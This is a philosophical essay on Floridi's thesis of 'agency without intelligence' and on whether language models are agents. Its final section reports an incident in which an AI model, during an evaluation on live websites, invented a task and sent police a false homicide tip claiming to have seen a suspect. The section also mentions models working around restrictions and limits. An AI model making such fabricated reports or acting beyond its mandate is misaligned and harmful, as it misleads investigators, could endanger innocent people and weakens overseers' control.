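According to Floridi, a language model works on the form of texts and not their meaning, so it uses statistics to do what people do by understanding. He credited reinforcement learning with ChatGPT's advantage over its predecessor, GPT-3. He called the result a form of agency never seen before, because it can "learn" and improve without having to be intelligent. A sea wave also affects the world, but it cannot learn to do so better. Floridi concluded that "we have liberated agency from intelligence", which he named *Agere sine Intelligere*, or acting without understanding.

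The editorial cites the 2004 paper for its idea of artificial agency. It doesn't repeat the three conditions, though the sea wave clearly fails the one requiring adaptability. In 2004 Floridi and Sanders argued that something can be a moral agent whether or not it has a mind, which let them avoid asking whether machines think. In 2023 Floridi said outright that they don't. If a language model turned out to understand what it writes, the 2004 thesis would still hold, but the model would no longer be an example of agency without intelligence.

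The phrase "never seen before" is also hard to reconcile with Floridi's own earlier work, which discussed Menace, a matchbox machine from the early 1960s that learned to play better without understanding anything. He could reply that Menace mastered one children's game while ChatGPT can discuss almost any subject, but that difference, though big, is one of range.

In 2025 Floridi defended what he calls the multiple realisability of agency. A property is multiply realisable if very different kinds of thing can have it. A clock can keep time with a pendulum, a quartz crystal or dripping water. If agency is multiply realisable, animals, companies and programs can all be agents even though they work differently inside.

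By 2026 Floridi was arguing that people should define AI in terms of agency. *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, pairs his chapter with one by Nyholm, who considers it an open question whether AI systems are agents in any philosophically interesting sense and would define AI in other terms. According to a symposium in Syndicate, Floridi thinks "artificial agency" is a more accurate name than "artificial intelligence" and is using it as the title of his next monograph. Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes AI systems as acting effectively "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning".

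In Floridi's theory, responsibility requires intentional states, and he now denies that AI systems have them. If he is right, a language model can be accountable but never responsible.

### What remains of the case against intelligence

Much of the evidence in the 2023 editorial consisted of mistakes made by language models. They invented references, struggled with simple mathematics and got the numbers in crochet instructions wrong. Google's chatbot Bard gave incorrect information in a demonstration, which cost the company over $100 billion in stock losses. ChatGPT gave a silly answer when Floridi asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, which is Laura.

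This evidence is out of date. Floridi himself noted that developers kept correcting such errors, and by late 2026 models had proved major theorems. Models still make things up, but so do people, and a silly mistake in one area doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence in another.

Floridi's claim that models process only form does not depend on their making mistakes. If it is true, a correct proof is no better evidence of understanding than a wrong sum. This is a weakness, because no performance could count against the claim. The claim also describes the model only by its calculations. A record of which neurons fire in a mathematician's brain would not include meaning either, but we don't conclude from this that mathematicians understand nothing. Under Floridi's own method, a question has no answer until someone states a level of abstraction, yet the editorial denies that models think,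 reason or understand without stating one.

According to the Syndicate symposium, Floridi argues that AI succeeds because people adapt the surroundings to the machine, which he calls "enveloping". A dishwasher gets plates as clean as a person does, but only because someone built a closed box in which spraying hot water is enough. Floridi also distinguishes rules that determine every legal move before anyone plays, as in chess, from rules that only restrict what people could do anyway, such as kicking a ball in football. He thinks AI can become the best player of anything that people can turn into a game with the first kind of rules, because it can then generate its own data by playing.

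Formal mathematics fits this description well. A formal proof language specifies in advance which steps are legal, and a computer can check each one, so a model can practise without a human judge. Success in mathematics is therefore less of a problem for Floridi than it first appears. But people use their intelligence to find proofs, and rules that make a proof easy to check don't show how to find it. Mathematicians can know exactly what would count as a proof of a conjecture and still search for one for generations, just as a chess player can know the rules without knowing which legal move is good.

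Nyholm and colleagues write in their introduction that it seems uncontroversial that AI systems have a form of intelligence if the word simply means a capacity for complex behaviour, but much more controversial if it requires genuine understanding, and perhaps conscious thought. Floridi has the second meaning in mind, but his thesis about multiple realisability then undermines his position, because understanding may be multiply realisable too. A dishwasher really does wash the dishes, although it doesn't scrub them. Likewise, the fact that people use different methods isn't enough to show that a model's statistical methods are not understanding.

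His argument about moral agents does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because the 2004 conditions apply to a language model in the same way however much or little it understands.

### One model at four levels

Whether a language model meets those conditions depends on what the observer records:

| What the observer records | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| one message and one reply | yes | no | no |
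| a whole conversation | yes | doubtful | yes, if the transcript is part of the system |
| weeks of work with tools and a memory, but not the stored notes | yes | yes | yes |
| the weights, the code and all stored text | yes | depends on how people run it | no |

When an observer considers only a single reply, the model is interactive because it takes in a message and gives an answer. The answer is a direct response to the message, so it shows little autonomy. If the model produces pages of intermediate reasoning first and the observer records them, she sees many changes of state without new input, which looks more like autonomy. But a single exchange cannot show whether the model would answer differently another time. Without that evidence of adaptability, the model is not an agent at this level of abstraction.

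**One conversation.** Suppose that a user explains that her family calls any disappointing meal "a Tuesday". She then says that last night's dinner was a real Tuesday, and the model says it is sorry the food was bad. Without the explanation it would probably have talked about the day of the week. It has learned something, although its weights are the same as before. If w stands for the weights, c for the conversation so far and x for the latest message, the chance of a reply y is

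p(y | c, x; w).

Only c has changed. If the observer compares just the latest message with the reply, she sees the same x produce a different y because of earlier exchanges, which is what adaptability means, but if she counts c as part of the model's state, she sees a fixed rule applied to a longer text.

To be consistent, Floridi should accept that learning within a conversation is adaptability, even when the model's weights are fixed. He says that a program is not adaptable if the observer can see that its rule follows from its state. The observer of Menace's tournament can see all the earlier games, and could work out from them how many beads every box now holds if he also knew the starting beads and the operator's instructions. Floridi still counts Menace as adaptable in the tournament, because the observer lacks that knowledge. Similarly, a chatbot's user can see the conversation but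 does not know the weights.

One remaining difference is that Menace keeps its lessons in its boxes, while a chat service typically sends the whole transcript back to the model with each new message. If the system is the weights alone, the transcript is outside it and the model is only responding to a longer input, but if the system is the whole chat service, the transcript is part of its state. Whether the system changes during a conversation therefore depends on where one draws its boundary.

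Autonomy is the weaker point at this level. The chatbot waits for the user, just as Menace waits for its opponent. It usually picks its tokens partly at random, which makes it as autonomous as Menace and open to the same doubt.

Suppose a company gives a language model a web browser, an e-mail account and a file for notes, and asks it to look for cheaper suppliers every night. The model decides which sites to open and whom to write to. When two suppliers ignore its long enquiries, it records this in its notes and sends shorter ones from then on. An observer who sees what it does over several weeks, but not the notes, will find that it meets all three conditions. The company's purchases can harm people, so the model is also a moral agent by Floridi's criterion.

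In 2023, Floridi meant a different kind of learning, the reinforcement learning that changed ChatGPT's weights before its release. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, objects that ChatGPT does not direct its own improvement. Its improvement is an expensive engineering project that firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and direct. On this view, the firm and its model together form the system that adapts from one version to the next. Floridi could accept that, because he counts companies as agents, but his main example of learning without intelligence would then include many intelligent engineers.

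### Weights that nobody can read

At the lowest level, the observer has the weights, the code and every stored text. The rule p stays the same and only the text varies, so the model is not adaptable and therefore not an agent. She can establish this without understanding the weights, by comparing the file before and after a month of use and finding no changes.

But Floridi also relied on explanation, since on his account SmartPaint stopped being an agent once the observer could see how it worked. An engineer can see every number in a language model and still be unable to explain why it wrote one sentence and not another, or to predict what it will write without running it.

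If a system stops being an agent only when the observer understands its mechanism, a language model will remain an agent until researchers can explain its weights. Two engineers studying the same weights could then disagree about whether the model is an agent because one of them knew more. Floridi can't accept this, because a level of abstraction is a set of observables and both engineers record the same ones. He would do better to say that a model with fixed weights is not an agent, whether or not anyone can explain them.

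The opacity of large language models helps the argument in a more practical way. Early users who could read a program's code could often predict what it would do, so there was good reason to include the code in the description. A published file of weights gives users no such advantage. Even the engineers who trained the model mostly have to study its behaviour, as users do, so leaving the weights out of the level of abstraction is less a matter of commercial convenience than leaving out the code was for the e-mail filter.

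The same opacity makes it harder to insist that there is no understanding inside. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe current models as essentially token-prediction machines, but note that their many-layered networks can contain higher-order patterns as well as simple statistical connections. Some of these patterns may work much like categories and help a model answer "What if?" questions about new situations. Their working paper, updated in July 2026, describes this ability as still relatively shallow and leaves open how far such models could get toward genuine logical reasoning. The theorems that models have proved suggest that they can get a long way, at least in mathematics.

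### Do language models act at all?

Some critics object more to "agency" than to "without intelligence". Wong (2025) complains that the literature, including Floridi's editorial, gives ethical and practical reasons for treating artificial systems as agents but never asks whether or how artificial agency is possible. This is a fair criticism of the editorial, which offers little more than the contrast with the sea wave, but less fair to Floridi's work as a whole, since most of the 2004 paper is about what an agent is. Wong could reply that a definition doesn't prove that anything satisfying it really acts. Floridi would probably answer that we can only judge whether something acts relative to a level of abstraction.

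Van Lier disputes the slogan's phrase "intelligence-free" and doubts that language models are agents. For van Lier, an agent is something that things can be "up to". It is normally up to a person whether she raises her hand to vote, but not whether she blushes. Floridi's three conditions include nothing like this. The closest he comes is to claim that artificial agents could have chosen differently. A language model may well give two different replies to the same prompt, but if a random draw made the difference, it is odd to say that the choice was up to the model. A better case for Floridi would be a model that compares several plans and picks the one that best fits its instructions. Van Lier would then have to explain what else a person does when something is up to her.

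*Transforming Agency*, a 2024 paper, also denies that transformers, the type of network behind these models, are agents. It calls them "interlocutionary automata", machines that take part in conversation, and considers how they change the agency of the people who use them. It warns against the phrase "agency without intelligence" and the better-known "stochastic parrots", which describes language models as repeating texts without understanding them. Floridi thought the parrot comparison underrated real parrots, which are intelligent, and overlooked how models combine their source texts in new ways. He preferred to compare models to lazy students who patch together an essay from a dozen recommended sources.

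Plants raise a different difficulty for the claim that AI was the first to separate successful action from intelligence. In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano discusses plants as successful actors that solve problems, and notes that whether this counts as intelligence probably depends on the definition. If it does not, successful action without intelligence is far older than computers. Floridi can accept this, because he said in 2023 that people have always known such agency in natural or supposedly supernatural forms, and that what is new is that we make it ourselves. If solving problems is enough for intelligence, plants and language models are both intelligent, so AI has not separated the two.

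Chai and Railton present the most serious challenge, although they don't direct it at Floridi. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities:

- representing the environment, oneself and the available actions
- having goals and using resources to pursue them
- assigning expected values to the available actions
- choosing and starting an action on that basis
- planning and monitoring a sequence of actions
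- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all this more or less independently

The larva of a sponge has a low agency profile. It cannot plan, but it can swim toward light, dodge threats and find a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has a similar profile. Chai and Railton think that early agents of this sort set off a virtuous circle. By acting, an agent finds out where its expectations were wrong. This makes it better at solving problems, which lets it act in more kinds of situation. On their account, intelligence, understood as flexible problem-solving, had to evolve together with the agency that sustained it.

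Chai and Railton see the same connection in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. According to its developers, it played better as they removed human input. Floridi sees this as what happens in a perfectly enveloped world, while Chai and Railton think it shows that the program got more feedback by acting more freely, and learned more deeply as a result.

Part of Floridi's disagreement with Chai and Railton is about words, since he would not count flexible problem-solving as intelligence unless it involved understanding. They agree about the simplest agents, because the larva acts successfully with hardly any intelligence in either sense. But their views lead to different expectations about AI. In his reply to Durante in Syndicate, Floridi says that AI performs remarkably well in artificially constituted domains and struggles in naturally constrained ones,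 so progress should depend on how far people rebuild the world to suit it. If Chai and Railton are right, systems that act more widely should become better at dealing with situations nobody prepared for them. "Agency without intelligence" would then describe an early stage of AI but be a poor description of what it is becoming.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, was running an automated test in which it had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area at the time and asking the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police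 a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the website contained no description of the killer.

The police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and no investigator had received it.

The model was the immediate source of the tip. It invented the task and wrote the message, and nobody at Anthropic had asked it to contact the police. But people at Anthropic were also a source, because their choices made it possible for the tip to reach a real police department. They had sent the model to live websites and written its instructions, which told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

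For Floridi, the model is accountable only if it is also an agent. It was interactive, and it had a good deal of autonomy, since it generated the task itself. The accounts of the incident don't cover whether it learned anything during the run, so they don't establish that it was adaptable. It might qualify as an agent if learning within a run counts as adaptability and a longer record showed such learning. But an investigator doesn't need to settle whether the model is an agent to see that it wrote the tip.

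The tip also passes Floridi's test for a morally qualifiable action, which depends only on what an action can cause. A more convincing message might have sent detectives after an innocent person. It is harder to say whether the model lied. A person who claimed to recall seeing a suspect she had never seen would be lying, but the model might only have been producing the sort of text people enter in such a form. Floridi's view that AI systems have no intentions would rule out a lie, while Dennett would ask which interpretation better predicts the model's behavior elsewhere.

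Anthropic answered for the tip. It notified the police and the other government agencies whose websites its models had misused, briefed the White House, and published an account of the tip and several similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. In the sense of accountability that Novelli and colleagues use, the police were one of the forums and Anthropic was the agent, a role the model could not have filled.

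Anthropic then took two measures from Floridi's list of penalties for artificial agents. It said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely, which corresponds to maintenance. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch similar behaviour. This is very close to Floridi's proposal to move an offending program to a disconnected part of the network. But Anthropic also disconnected evaluations that didn't use Haiku 4.5, because the weakness was in how it ran and monitored its tests, and penalising only Haiku 4.5 would have left that weakness in place for the next model.

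In its report, Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The false tip does not fit that explanation very well, because nothing blocked the model and the instructions did not rule out using the form. Training a model to stop at obstacles might not have prevented the tip, but a rule against submitting forms on live websites would have addressed it directly.

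Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, warn that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because this can shift blame from the company onto an opaque neural network. Claude is the subject of every item in Anthropic's list of incidents: Claude exploits a flaw, submits a form, works around a restriction or uses a link-shortening service to get past a limit. But this wording did not divert attention from the companies. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its instructions, and the police addressed their demands to technology companies.
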